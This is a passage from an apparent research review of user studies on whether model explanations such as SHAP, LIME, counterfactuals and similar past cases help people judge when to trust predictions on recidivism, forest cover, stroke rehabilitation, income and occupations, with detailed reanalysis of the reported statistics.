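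When there are only two possible answers, appropriate trust is the same as a correct final answer, because rejecting a wrong prediction leaves only the right one. Chen and colleagues make the more general point that once people can see the model's prediction, testing whether they recognise its errors also tests whether they know the answer.

This creates a tension between the second requirement and the third. Suppose the model is confident on 16 cases, where it is right 90 per cent of the time, and unsure on the other 16, where it is right 60 per cent of the time. Someone who always follows it can expect 24 correct answers. Someone who follows it on the confident cases and tosses a coin on the rest has recognised its uncertainty perfectly, but can expect only 22.4. Ignoring the model on the unsure cases helps only people who can do better than 60 per cent on those cases by themselves. Someone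 who is right on 65 per cent of them can expect 24.8 correct answers overall. People who know nothing about forests do best to follow the model even when its confidence is barely above chance.

### Attributions on a familiar subject

Wang and Yin summarise the results by how many requirements each format met.

| Experiment | Participants' view of their own knowledge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Higher | Feature attributions met more of the requirements than other formats; counterfactuals did not seem to improve calibrated trust |
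| Forest cover | Lower | Many of the formats met none of the requirements |
| More complex model, familiar subject | Higher | Feature attributions again met more of the requirements |

*Are Explanations Helpful?* describes counterfactuals as the format thought to resemble the way people explain decisions, yet they did not help people decide when to trust the model. This may be because a counterfactual gives people less to check against what they know. A feature attribution such as "Age raised this 60-year-old's predicted risk" will strike many readers as odd, whereas a counterfactual such as "With two fewer earlier offences, he would have been predicted not to reoffend" sounds reasonable whether or not the prediction is right.

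The success of attributions agrees with Hase and Bansal's result for LIME, the only format that significantly improved people's predictions of the income model's output. Income, too, is a subject most people know something about. In *Rules or Weights?*, where neutral labels kept people from using such knowledge, neither format was better on both datasets. These experiments differ in too many other ways to show that prior knowledge made the difference, but their results are consistent with that explanation.

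The third experiment is a demanding test for attributions, because in a complex model what a reader learns from one case may not apply to the next. Attributions still had their advantage. Perhaps the complex model behaved much like a linear one on most cases, or perhaps attributions help mainly by giving people reasons to check, which does not require the weights to be exactly the same from case to case.

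### Why knowledge might be necessary

Wang and Yin conclude that the effects of explanations differ widely between subjects that people know more and less about. Chen and colleagues offer a theory of why. They distinguish three things that a person might understand about a case x:

f(x), the true answer

g(x), the model's prediction

z(x), which is 1 if g(x) differs from f(x) and 0 otherwise

Most explanation methods compute their output from g alone. Chen and colleagues use causal diagrams to prove that such an explanation can improve a person's understanding of g, but not of f or z without some assumption about what the person already knows. They call this knowledge "task-specific intuitions" and give the example of believing that older people tend not to reoffend.

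Suppose a model predicts spruce or fir for high ground and other trees for low ground. For an area at 3,000 metres, the attribution shows that elevation pushed the prediction towards spruce or fir. The model would be right in a region where spruce and fir grow on high ground and wrong in one where they grow in the valleys, but its prediction and explanation would be the same in both. A reader who doesn't know where these trees grow therefore can't tell whether the prediction is right, and a clearer explanation of the same model would not help.

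The theory fits the failure to calibrate trust on forest cover. It may also explain why recognising uncertainty would help little there, since people had no better answer to use instead. But it does not explain why many formats also failed to improve understanding of the model. According to Chen and colleagues, explanations can improve this understanding even when people know nothing about the subject.

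A different effect of knowledge may explain this part of the result. Celar and Byrne, in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, cite research showing that familiar content helps people think of counterexamples and rule out possibilities. Their participants found the chemical app harder to predict than the drink-driving app. Participants who had to remember the effects of unfamiliar forest measurements through 32 cases may have had the same difficulty. They might have remembered little of the explanation, even if it contained the answer to a survey question.

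Chen and colleagues also ran experiments with people, using explanations that the researchers controlled instead of computing from a model. When the researchers removed people's intuitions about the task, people agreed with the predicted answers more often. People also agreed more often when an explanation matched their intuitions. Chen and colleagues state that these experiments support the theory but don't directly test its theorems.

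These findings suggest a risk in using attributions on familiar subjects. A reader who believes that older people seldom reoffend has a reason to doubt a model that treats age as raising the risk. The doubt is useful if the belief is true, but a false belief leads the reader to reject correct predictions. An explanation that happens to agree with a prejudice will also make a wrong prediction more convincing. Prior knowledge helps with calibration only to the extent that it is accurate, and the pilot study asked people how much they thought they knew, which doesn't show whether their knowledge was accurate.

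### What else differed between defendants and forests

Random assignment to formats makes the comparisons within each topic trustworthy, but it doesn't help in comparing reoffending with forest cover. With only one familiar topic and one unfamiliar one, any other difference between the topics could explain a difference in results, however many people take part.

The gap between people's accuracy and the model's is a plausible rival explanation. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) reports that when predicting reoffending, people working alone were only about 7 percentage points less accurate than a model that was right 68.4 per cent of the time. Its experiments included tasks with gaps of different sizes because earlier researchers had suggested that people and models need to be about equally good to do better together than either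 does alone.

People may be nearly as accurate as the model because they have prior knowledge or because the model is weak. Reoffending is hard for anyone to predict, so people may come close to the model without knowing much. They also lose little accuracy when they overrule it. If forest cover is easier to predict from measurements, the model can be far more accurate than people, and nearly every attempt to correct it will make the predictions worse. An experimenter could distinguish the effect of prior knowledge from that of model accuracy by choosing forest cases on which the model is about as accurate as it is on defendants, then checking whether the explanations still fail.

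The type of feature may also matter. Age and earlier offences are easy to picture, and most people can guess whether each should raise or lower the predicted risk. Forest records typically contain measurements such as elevation, slope and distance to water. In Warren and colleagues' drink-driving experiment, numerical features were harder to learn about than yes-or-no features. People might therefore find forests easier to learn about if they were described as "high" or "low" and "near water" or "far from water", even if they knew no more about trees.

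People may also care more about crime than forest cover, and people interested in a case are more likely to read its explanation. Seeing 32 forest areas in a row could bore even a careful participant. Comparing how long people spent on the explanations for each topic would be a rough check on this.

Sample size could account for a little of the difference. If the five groups were equal in size, there were about 156 people per group for reoffending and 112 for forest cover. If an explanation had the same true effect in both experiments, 0.3 standard deviations, a standard comparison with the control group would detect it about 76 per cent of the time for reoffending and 61 per cent for forest cover. In 29 per cent of such pairs of experiments, the effect would be significant for reoffending but not for forest cover.

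Lower statistical power is less likely to explain why a format met none of the three requirements. With the same assumed effect on three independent measures, a format would miss all three on forest cover only about 6 per cent of the time. But counting requirements doesn't show how much the effects differed, which takes a direct comparison of an explanation's effect in the reoffending task with its effect in the forest cover task. With these samples, the two effects would have to differ by about half a standard deviation for that test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

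A better test of Wang and Yin's account could use their entry survey, which asked people how familiar they were with the task. If knowledge makes explanations work, people who know more about reoffending should gain more from attributions than people who know less, even with the same cases, features and model. A short factual quiz would be better still, because self-ratings are a poor measure of knowledge. An experimenter could also teach half of the forest participants where spruce and fir grow before showing them any predictions, which would change their knowledge without changing the task.

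### Changing what people know

Researchers have since compared SHAP with DiCE on pretrial risk and modelled how people reason about forest cover. Most of the evidence on familiarity comes from other studies.

Celar and Byrne's two apps are the cleanest comparison, since only the labels differed. When the app was correct, people also found its explanations more helpful in the familiar version. But everyone received explanations, so the comparison does not show that explanations make more difference when people have prior knowledge. Wang and Yin's account depends on this claim, and testing it requires a group without explanations for each topic.

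*Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) made a similar comparison with images. People judged whether a neural network had correctly classified images from a familiar set and characters from Kannada, a script used in southern India. Their judgements of the Kannada images were closer to the middle of a five-point scale, and they had great difficulty spotting the misclassified ones. The association between the type of image and correct judgements was highly significant but small (0.11, p < .0001). If half of the judgements were about each set, accuracy differed by at most about 11 percentage points, close to the 10 points in Celar and Byrne's experiment.

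The same participants rated explanations of Kannada images at 4.37 on average when the classification was correct and 3.71 when it was wrong. The paper suggests that people may call an explanation helpful simply because they can see that the classification is right. If so, familiarity could raise ratings on any subject without making the explanations more useful. Wang and Yin's behavioural measures and factual questions are less open to this problem than the self-ratings in their exit survey.

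Other experiments compare different groups of people on the same subject. In *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022), crowdsourced participants and a targeted group, which included professional users of a risk assessment tool, predicted reoffending with algorithmic support. Both groups predicted more accurately with the support, but the only statistically significant gains were those of the targeted group relative to the crowdsourced one. This is consistent with the idea that people with relevant knowledge benefit more from a model, but it is not evidence for any particular format, because the benefit came from the support as a whole. In focus groups, the professionals said they would not want a fully automated system but saw value in using one to double-check difficult cases.

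*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) found no such benefit from explanations in predictive policing. It compared retired police officers with people who had no police background, and no form of explanation led to appropriate trust. The officers probably knew their subject far better than Wang and Yin's participants knew reoffending, so they should have benefited if knowledge were enough to make explanations work. Knowledge may still be necessary, as Chen and colleagues argue, but the explanation also has to contain something that an officer can recognise as wrong from what they know about crime.

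## Feature weights against counterfactuals when the model is wrong

Wang and Yin found that counterfactuals did not seem to help people decide when to trust a model of reoffending. Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, also tested counterfactuals on predictions of reoffending, and analysed separately the defendants for whom the model was wrong. One kind of counterfactual helped people on those cases, while SHAP did not measurably help. Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, report a similar advantage for counterfactuals among therapists and students who assessed stroke patients. In both experiments, people may have recognised the model's errors or may simply have trusted the model less. The difference matters a great deal if the model is usually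 right, because people who simply trust it less could also reject many correct predictions.

### Pretrial risk scores with SHAP or DiCE

Ibrahim and colleagues trained boosted decision trees on the COMPAS records of US defendants. The model predicted reoffending from age, earlier convictions, juvenile felony charges, juvenile misdemeanour charges, the type of offence, and whether the current charge was a felony or a misdemeanour. Participants, all US crowdworkers, saw these six facts as well as the defendant's race and gender, which the model did not use. They rated from 0 to 10 how likely the defendant was to commit another crime before trial.

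Of the 738 people who took part, 559 passed the attention checks and gave usable answers. Each made 30 predictions about defendants from a pool of 300. One group saw only the profiles, another also saw the model's risk score, and the other four saw the score with an explanation.

The SHAP explanations listed the features that raised the defendant's risk above the average and those that lowered it, most influential first. The complete version gave both lists in full, and the selective version gave only the top feature from each. The counterfactual groups saw three altered profiles from DiCE. Any of the six features could change in the diverse version, but the selective version changed only age, earlier convictions and whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanour.

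### From predictions to gains

Dividing a participant's answer by 10 gives a predicted probability f. The outcome o is 1 if the defendant reoffended and 0 otherwise, and the prediction score is

1 − (f − o)²

averaged over the 30 cases. Someone who answers 7 therefore scores 0.91 if the defendant reoffends and 0.51 if not. Ibrahim and colleagues then compared each group's average with two reference points:

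gain = (S_group − S_baseline) / (S_model − S_baseline)

A gain of 0 means the group did no better than people who saw only the profiles, and a gain of 1 means it did as well as the model. The model averaged 0.80, and the group with the unexplained risk score averaged 0.76. The published gains imply a baseline of about 0.71, so this group's gain was (0.76 − 0.71) / (0.80 − 0.71), or 0.56.

| Shown with the profile | Prediction score | Gain |
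|---|---|---|
| Risk score alone | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Risk score and complete SHAP lists | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Risk score and selective SHAP lists | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Risk score and diverse counterfactuals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Risk score and selective counterfactuals | 0.74 | 0.38 |

All four groups with explanations predicted better than the baseline group (p < .005), but none did significantly better than the group that saw the score alone. All five groups did worse than the model by itself. The gains exaggerate the differences between the groups because the gap between the baseline and the model is only 0.09. The five prediction scores span about 0.02.

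Cautious answers also score well under the formula. A person who answered 5 for every defendant would score 0.75, a gain of about 0.44, without reading any of the profiles. The diverse-counterfactual group did about as well, and the baseline group did worse. The risk score may have helped people partly by making their answers less extreme.

### When the risk score was wrong

Ibrahim and colleagues then analyzed only the model's errors: false positives, where it wrongly predicted that a defendant would reoffend, and false negatives, where it wrongly predicted that a defendant would not. They compared each explanation group with the group that saw only the score, allowing for differences between participants and between defendants. Only the group given diverse counterfactuals did significantly better than the score-only group on these cases (p < .05).

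This group did better on the model's errors, but its overall score was 0.75, against 0.76 for people who saw the model's score without an explanation. Taken at face value, this means the group did worse when the model was right. That could happen if counterfactuals made people move their answers away from the model's score whether or not it was right.

Suppose the model gives a defendant an 8 and a participant answers 6 instead of 8. If the defendant does not reoffend, the participant scores 0.64 instead of 0.36, a gain of 0.28. If the defendant does reoffend, the participant scores 0.84 instead of 0.96, a loss of 0.12. If the model is wrong about 30 per cent of such defendants, the gains and losses cancel out. A participant could therefore do better on the model's errors by answering this way for every defendant, without knowing which predictions were wrong.

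*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) and *Beyond AI advice* (2026) use signal detection theory to separate these two possibilities. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* distinguishes sensitivity, the ability to tell correct outputs from errors, from the threshold of evidence a person requires before accepting an output. *Beyond AI advice* shows that the best threshold depends on whether the AI or the person is more accurate. Results for the model's errors alone cannot show whether counterfactuals improved people's sensitivity or raised their threshold. Separate results for the model's correct predictions would help settle this.

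Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that their result shows how some explanations could disguise or legitimise wrong predictions. That goes further than the evidence, because they do not report that people did significantly worse on these cases when given an explanation than when given the score alone.

### Who judged the model correctly?

Because each participant saw a different set of defendants, the model was more accurate for some participants than for others. In the exit survey for *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, participants rated the algorithm's accuracy on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely". Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether people gave higher ratings if the model had been more accurate on their own 30 cases. Ratings rose with accuracy only in the diverse-counterfactual group (p < .05), and this doesn't show that people in that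 group knew how often the model was right.

Ibrahim and colleagues also asked participants how fair the algorithm was, and compared the answers with the difference between its false positive rates for Black and white defendants. Only people with complete SHAP lists tended to rate the model as less fair when that difference was larger. The analysis covered the 72 per cent of participants for whom the rate was at least as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Each rate depends only on those of the 30 defendants who were of one race and did not reoffend, so chance must have affected it considerably.

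The results for counterfactuals and SHAP are two from a large set, so they don't establish that counterfactuals reveal accuracy and SHAP reveals fairness. The paper's summary covers five measures of reliability for each of five groups, or 25 combinations. Seven were significant, and five of those were on the same measure. On that measure, people in every group, including the one shown no explanation, relied more on the model if it had been more accurate on their cases (p < .008).

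The two results about accuracy and fairness came from the other 20 combinations. If there were no real effects, 20 independent tests would produce at least two significant results 26 per cent of the time, and at least two in the desired direction about 9 per cent of the time. The better performance on the model's errors is one of four comparisons, and four independent tests would produce at least one significant result in favour of an explanation about 10 per cent of the time by chance.

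The word "only" causes a further problem. Gelman (2005), in *the difference*, warns against concluding that two effects differ because one is significant and the other is not. Suppose the slope relating ratings to accuracy is 0.5 in one group and 0.4 in another, each with a standard error of 0.24. The first slope is significant (p = .04) and the second is not (p = .10), but the difference between them is 0.1 with a standard error of 0.34, which is no evidence that they differ. To show that diverse counterfactuals are better than SHAP for judging accuracy, an experimenter would have to compare the slopes directly.

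Other measures from the survey give little reason to prefer either format. People who felt more confident were not more accurate in any group, and people who found the explanation more useful did not predict better. Participants in every group lowered the model's scores more for Black defendants than for white ones. The difference was 0.15 points when the score had no explanation and 0.59 with diverse counterfactuals, the largest of any group. One participant wrote that they did this deliberately because they assumed the algorithm would be racist. However, no explanation significantly reduced the gap between participants' own false positive rates for Black and white defendants.

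### Complaints about the counterfactuals

Participants made more criticisms of the counterfactuals than of the SHAP lists, and their criticisms were more specific. Those who criticised the lists mostly disagreed about whether a feature should raise or lower the risk. One person in a counterfactual group objected that the explanations "told me how the algorithm could have decided differently but not why". Another thought the altered profiles were too different from the real defendant, with very high numbers of convictions, unrelated crimes or extreme age differences, and wrote, "None of them seemed really appropriate so I started ignoring them".

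The DiCE settings help to explain these complaints. Ibrahim and colleagues generated the counterfactuals at random and let age take any value from 18 to 96, so DiCE could return the profile of an 80-year-old as a counterfactual for a 20-year-old. People who saw the selective counterfactuals, which limited the changes to three features, still complained about the emphasis on age. They rated the explanations 2.85 out of 5 for usefulness on average, while the average for each of the other groups was between 3 and 4.

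An odd counterfactual can still be informative. One participant thought the algorithm "was off base" because it would have given a defendant a lower score for having more juvenile misdemeanour charges. If the model really worked that way, the participant had a good reason to doubt it in general, but not evidence that its prediction for this defendant was wrong. A strange age may come only from the random search. Either kind of oddity could make people trust the score less, which would improve their answers on the model's errors for the reason given above.

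Another participant lowered the score when a defendant was close to the age at which the model would have predicted a lower risk. This strategy uses the counterfactual to judge the model's confidence. It works only if the counterfactual is close to the smallest change that would alter the prediction, which a random search does not guarantee.

### Assessing stroke patients

Lee and Chew's participants watched videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink. They judged how fully each patient completed the movement and whether the patient compensated with other parts of the body, for instance by leaning. A neural network made the same judgements from a table of measurements, such as joint angles and distances between joints. The model's data were therefore tabular, but the participants could also see the patient.

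Seven therapists, who averaged almost 13 years' experience in stroke rehabilitation, and ten students with none each used two versions of the system. One version used SHAP to find the three most important measurements and drew a chart comparing them on the patient's affected and unaffected sides. The chart showed which features mattered and their values, so it was closer to feature importance than to signed attributions. The other version showed the same chart, along with up to three DiCE counterfactuals in words. For example, lower values for shoulder and elbow movement would have changed the assessment from a full to a limited range of motion.

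Lee and Chew took more care than Ibrahim and colleagues to keep the counterfactuals plausible. They searched for nearby cases, changed only the features SHAP had selected, and based the permitted ranges on patients' normal movements.

With each version, participants assessed eight cases, first from the video alone and then with the model's output and explanation. The model was wrong on five of the eight. The two groups made 136 final assessments with each version, and 29 more were correct with the counterfactual version (p < .01). Students made 24 more correct assessments out of 80 (p < .01), and therapists made 5 more out of 56 (p < .1).

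Lee and Chew describe this as a 21 per cent reduction in overreliance, but that figure (29 out of 136) is the net change in correct decisions. It combines fewer acceptances of wrong outputs with fewer acceptances of right ones. The next table separates these two effects, using the number of right and wrong outputs each group saw.

| Group | Wrong outputs seen | Fewer accepted with counterfactuals | Right outputs seen | Fewer accepted with counterfactuals |
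|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 35 | 11 (31%) | 21 | 6 (29%) |
| Students | 50 | 28 (56%) | 30 | 4 (13%) |
| All | 85 | 39 (46%) | 51 | 10 (20%) |

Overreliance therefore fell by much more than 21 per cent of the cases where it was possible. Counterfactuals reduced the students' acceptance of wrong outputs far more than their acceptance of right ones, so the students seem to have become better at telling the two apart. The therapists' acceptance of right and wrong outputs fell by almost the same amount. Their extra correct decisions came from a general reluctance to follow the model, which helps when the model is wrong on five cases out of eight.

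In ordinary use, that reluctance would lead to more wrong decisions. If the model were wrong on one case in ten and people reacted to right and wrong outputs as they did here, the therapists would make about 23 fewer correct decisions per 100 with counterfactuals, and the students about 6 fewer. The students' better discernment would not make up for the correct outputs they rejected.

### How much did the counterfactuals change?

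Comparing people's final assessments with their own first ones gives a smaller estimate. Lee and Chew report this comparison in F1 scores, which measure accuracy by accounting for both missed cases and false alarms. The change in score is how far performance fell after people saw a wrong output.

| Group | Fall with feature importance alone | Fall with counterfactuals added |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 8.6 points | 2.8 points |
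| Students | 18.0 points | 14.0 points |

Counterfactuals reduced the drop in performance after a wrong output by about 6 points for therapists and 4 for students. These differences are hard to reconcile with the counts, since students with counterfactuals rejected 56 percentage points more of the wrong outputs. F1 and simple accuracy can diverge, but a gap this wide suggests that much of the advantage was already present in the first assessments, perhaps because some videos were easier to judge. Comparing people's performance with their first assessments is therefore a better measure of the explanations' effect. Even with counterfactuals, people did worse after seeing a wrong output than they had alone.

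The experiment also can't separate the effect of the counterfactuals from the effect of having more to read. Participants took 75 seconds over a decision with the counterfactuals and 57 seconds without them. The extra time fits Lee and Chew's expectation that counterfactuals would make people think more analytically, but another paragraph of relevant text might also have slowed people down. A third version with a different explanation of equal length would have tested this.

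People trusted the system less when it included counterfactuals, rating their trust at 45 out of 100 instead of 74. Lee and Chew note that 45 is closer to the share of cases the model got right, 37.5 per cent, and suggest that counterfactuals may help people estimate a model's accuracy. But any explanation that lowered trust would have brought the ratings closer to that figure. The network's F1 scores on the full data were 93 for range of motion and 79 for compensation, so in normal use a rating of 74 would have matched its performance better than 45.

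Participants also found the version without counterfactuals more useful and less frustrating (both p < .01), but when asked to choose, eight picked each version and one was undecided. *Clinicians' Voice* (2024), which interviewed ten people about explanations in healthcare, found a clearer preference for feature importance over counterfactuals and rules. Two of the ten said they already knew feature importance and might be biased towards it. Interviewees thought counterfactuals took longer to understand but could offer deeper insight.

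An exploratory analysis in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* gives some support for the benefit on wrong predictions, as it linked counterfactuals to higher accuracy when a loan model was wrong. But counterfactuals do not always make people more sceptical. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), people shown counterfactuals with a range of values instead of a single one relied on an AI system significantly more than a control group did. Ordinary counterfactuals showed a non-significant trend in the same direction. The increase with ranges disappeared when the experimenters hid important features from participants.

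### Judges and imaginary changes

In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) studied judges rather than crowdworkers. They asked eight sitting US state judges to think aloud while deciding whether to release defendants in realistic invented cases. The judges had served for 16 years on average, and all worked in districts that use the Public Safety Assessment, a points system that turns nine facts about a defendant into risk scores. A separate table converts the scores into a recommendation about release. The judges decided each case with the recommendation in view, then saw counterfactuals and could revise their decision.

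These counterfactuals were much simpler than those in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment. Each changed a single fact, such as the number of times the defendant had failed to appear in court. Because the system uses few facts, the researchers could check every possible change and show which ones would make the recommendation more or less restrictive.

The judges nevertheless thought the changes were real. One saw a counterfactual with one missed court appearance instead of two and thought that the record now contained only one. Others could not understand how the same defendant had changed in two directions at once. Several wanted details of a pending charge that existed only in the counterfactual. All the judges had completed a tutorial and answered comprehension questions beforehand.

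Once the researchers explained that the changes were hypothetical, the judges generally ignored them and kept their original decisions. Yacoby and colleagues gave the last four judges a live presentation on what counterfactuals mean and how to use them. Nearly all of them could then explain the idea in their own words, but they treated the counterfactuals as the first four had.

Yacoby and colleagues trace the difficulty to legal training. Lawyers learn to ask whether an injury would have happened if the defendant had acted differently, which is a question about the defendant's conduct. A counterfactual explanation instead changes the defendant's record to show how the risk tool works. Judges who must decide about the person in front of them may see no reason to consider a different record.

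The judges may have been right to ignore the counterfactuals. Many said they gave more weight to the charge and the defendant's history than to the risk scores, and a judge who makes little use of the scores has little need for an explanation of them. The study had no group that saw feature attributions, and it didn't measure whether the decisions were correct. It therefore doesn't show that SHAP would have served judges better, or that counterfactuals would fail with a different screen design or longer training.

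The results from crowdworkers may have another explanation. A participant who mistakes a counterfactual for new facts about the defendant will move towards the opposite prediction, away from the model's score. This would improve answers when the model is wrong and worsen them when it is right, the same pattern as in the diverse-counterfactual group. Ibrahim and colleagues' results do not show how many people made this mistake, if any. Researchers could easily check by asking participants, after a few cases, what the defendant's actual record was.

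A judge who misread a counterfactual in the same way might detain someone because of a conviction that appears only in the counterfactual. Yacoby and colleagues point out that this would probably violate the person's right to due process.

One of the eight judges described how counterfactuals could help. If a single change moved the recommendation by several steps, this judge would ask why the tool was so sensitive and might trust it less. A counterfactual might also show that an old failure to appear had affected the recommendation, and the judge might then hear in court that the defendant had since been through treatment and turned their life around. The tool could not take this into account, so the judge would have a reason to discount the old failure. Yacoby and colleagues suggest letting judges ask the tool about a particular change, instead of listing changes they did not ask about.

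## Similar cases and wrong predictions: income and stock-market experiments

Feature attributions, rules and counterfactuals describe only what a model does. A similar past case can also show what actually happened, and so whether the model was right about that case. Two experiments had different results on whether this helps people reject wrong predictions. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found that people were less likely to follow a model's wrong predictions about income when shown similar cases than when shown LIME. Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations*, found that when the model was confident, people trading shares did worse with similar cases than with SHAP or rules.

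### Judging incomes alone, then with a model

Chen and colleagues selected 26 people from 237 volunteers. Nearly three quarters had a graduate degree, and 42 per cent considered themselves experts in machine learning. Half of the participants judged incomes, and the other half judged occupations from short biographies.

In the income task, participants saw nine facts about a person, such as age, occupation and weekly hours, and decided whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They practised on five people with feedback, then judged 16 more on their own. They then judged the same 16 again while thinking aloud, this time seeing the prediction of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. For eight of the 16, they also saw LIME weights as a bar chart. For the other eight, they saw the two most similar people in the model's training data, with each person's predicted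 and actual income group.

The model was right on 80.8 per cent of new cases, but the experimenters chose ten correct and six wrong predictions for each participant, so its accuracy in the experiment was 62.5 per cent. The table gives the share of correct answers. The last two rows come from adding up the published counts.

| Income predictions | Alone | With LIME | With similar people |
|---|---|---|---|
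| All | 61% | 61% | 71% |
| Model right | 73% | 86% | 91% |
| Model wrong | 41% | 18% | 38% |

Since there were only two possible answers, the last row implies that people agreed with 82 per cent of the model's wrong predictions when they saw LIME and 62 per cent when they saw similar people. On their own, they had made the same mistake as the model in 59 per cent of these cases.

Chen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and the income results are uncertain. Compared with working alone, the overall gain with similar people had a p-value of .07, and the fall with LIME on wrong predictions had a p-value of .09. The two formats were also tested on different cases. On the 39 wrong predictions shown with LIME, participants gave 14 correct answers when they first worked alone and 7 with LIME. On the 39 shown with similar people, they gave 18 correct answers alone and 15 with similar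 people. The drop was therefore four answers larger with LIME, among 13 participants.

When shown examples of similar people, participants did better than they had alone and better than the model, which few experiments have achieved. But the model made far more errors than it would in normal use. If it were right 80.8 per cent of the time and people reacted to right and wrong predictions as they did here, they would be correct about 81 per cent of the time with these examples and 73 per cent with LIME, which is no better than the model alone.

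### Three kinds of intuition

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, the theoretical paper led by Chacha Chen, argued that people need intuitions about a task to detect a model's errors. Valerie Chen's group, which ran the income experiment, wanted to see which intuitions people use. They defined intuition broadly, as the beliefs and rules of thumb a person brings to a decision, and found three kinds in what participants said.

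Intuition about the outcome is a direct sense of what the answer should be. One participant disagreed with the model's prediction about a truck driver and ignored it, because drivers who haul private goods can be very well paid. When people had no strong view, they studied the explanation more closely, and if they found nothing wrong with it, they tended to accept the prediction.

Intuition about features is a person's sense of how much each fact should count and how facts combine. When participants saw LIME's weights, they compared them with their own beliefs. One agreed that age was important but was surprised by how much weight it had. When participants saw examples of similar people, they used the same knowledge to judge whether two people were alike and what a difference between them implied. For example, one participant reasoned that a person who worked longer hours than a similar person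 probably earned more.

Intuition about the model's limits includes general beliefs, such as that AI is bad at rare cases or may be biased about gender. It also includes noticing signs that a particular prediction is unreliable.

Each kind of intuition gave people a different reason to overrule the model: a strong opposing view of the outcome, a fault in the explanation, or a sign that the prediction was unreliable. None of these guarantees a better answer. Four times in the income task, people had the right answer on their own and the model agreed, but they changed to a wrong answer after seeing the LIME explanation. Chen and colleagues say this was mostly because people objected to some detail of the explanation, such as the exact size of a weight.

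Chen and colleagues also argue that LIME disrupts people's own sense of the outcome. In the income task, people who had answered correctly on their own switched to the model's wrong answer in 8 of 14 instances with LIME. In five of these eight, they said they had little idea of the answer, and in the other three they agreed with the explanation after looking at only some of the features. But people shown similar cases gave up correct answers almost as often, in 9 of 18 instances. The formats differed more when people had initially made the same mistake as the model. They corrected themselves in 6 of 21 instances with similar cases and in only 1 of 25 with LIME.

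### When the model was wrong about both neighbours

In this invented case, the model predicts that a truck driver earns less than $50,000.

| | Person to judge | Neighbour 1 | Neighbour 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 46 | 44 | 49 |
| Occupation | Truck driver | Truck driver | Truck driver |
| Education | High school | High school | Some college |
| Hours per week | 55 | 50 | 60 |
| Model's prediction | Below $50,000 | Below $50,000 | Below $50,000 |
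| Actual income | Unknown | Above $50,000 | Above $50,000 |

The model underestimated both neighbours, so it may underestimate truck drivers who work long hours. A reader can infer this without knowing what drivers earn. The LIME weights for the same prediction might show that the hours raised the estimate and the education lowered it, but the reader would need some idea of drivers' pay to tell that the estimate was too low.

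The reader needs both the actual incomes and the neighbours' predictions, which are in the last two rows of the table. Without the actual incomes, the three identical predictions would seem to confirm each other. If the table showed the incomes but not the neighbours' predictions, the reader would see that similar people earn more but couldn't tell whether the model was wrong about them. It might have correctly predicted a high income for both neighbours, and a relevant difference might justify its prediction for this person.

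The income experiment shows how much this warning mattered.

| Neighbours the model got wrong | Wrong predictions seen | Wrong predictions rejected | Correct predictions seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| One | 9 | 1 | 16 |
| Neither | 17 | 3 | 49 |

When the model had been wrong about both neighbours, its prediction for the person in question was always wrong, and people usually rejected it. They rejected only 4 of the other 26 wrong predictions (15 per cent), no better than the 18 per cent they rejected with LIME. Nearly all the advantage of showing similar people therefore came from the third of wrong predictions where the model had been wrong about both neighbours. Someone who followed the model except in those cases would have been right 75 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the participants were.

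Having just one bad neighbour was not a useful sign that a prediction was wrong, because it was about as common among correct predictions (16 of 65) as among wrong ones (9 of 39). People were right to give it little weight.

LIME's bars also gave a weaker sign that a prediction might be wrong, but people hardly used it. Some participants said they doubted a prediction when the weights for and against it were nearly equal. Chen and colleagues classed an explanation as closely balanced if the difference between the two totals was in the lowest quarter. In the income task, 20 of the 33 closely balanced predictions were wrong, compared with 19 of the other 71. People rejected only 4 of those 20 errors and 3 of the other 19. Readers have to add up the bars to notice a close balance, which is harder than seeing that the model was wrong about a similar person.

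### Occupations from biographies

The text task gave broadly similar results. Participants read a biography and chose the person's occupation from five options, with help from a model. The model was right on 75.4 per cent of new cases and, again, 62.5 per cent of the cases used in the experiment.

| Biographies | Alone | With LIME | With similar biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | 64% | 71% |
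| Model right | 68% | 89% | 85% |
| Model wrong | 47% | 23% | 49% |

Here the fall on wrong predictions with LIME was significant (p < .01), as was the overall gain with similar biographies (p = .04). LIME highlighted words in the biography, and some participants said this made them scan the colours instead of reading.

Similar biographies were also useful in more ways than similar income records. People learned new clues from them, such as an organisation named in both texts that suggested the person was a teacher. People still answered correctly on 10 of the 29 biographies that the model misjudged when it had not been wrong about both neighbours. In an income table, the neighbours have the same columns as the person being judged, so they offer fewer new clues.

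After both tasks, 11 participants preferred LIME, 10 preferred similar cases and 5 had no preference. Seven of the 11 who preferred LIME had done better with similar cases.

### Trading shares with a confident model

Cau and colleagues recruited about 250 people online and analysed 734 decisions by the 184 who passed the attention checks. These participants had little or no trading experience, and each made four decisions about whether to buy or sell shares. A random forest used five indicators, such as volatility and the tone of economic news, to predict whether the price would be higher or lower in seven days. It was right about 71 per cent of the time on later data. Participants saw a price chart, the indicators, the prediction and the model's confidence as a percentage. They earned 50 pence for each correct decision.

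One of the four decisions came without an explanation, and each of the others had a different format. Cau and colleagues named the formats after three styles of reasoning:

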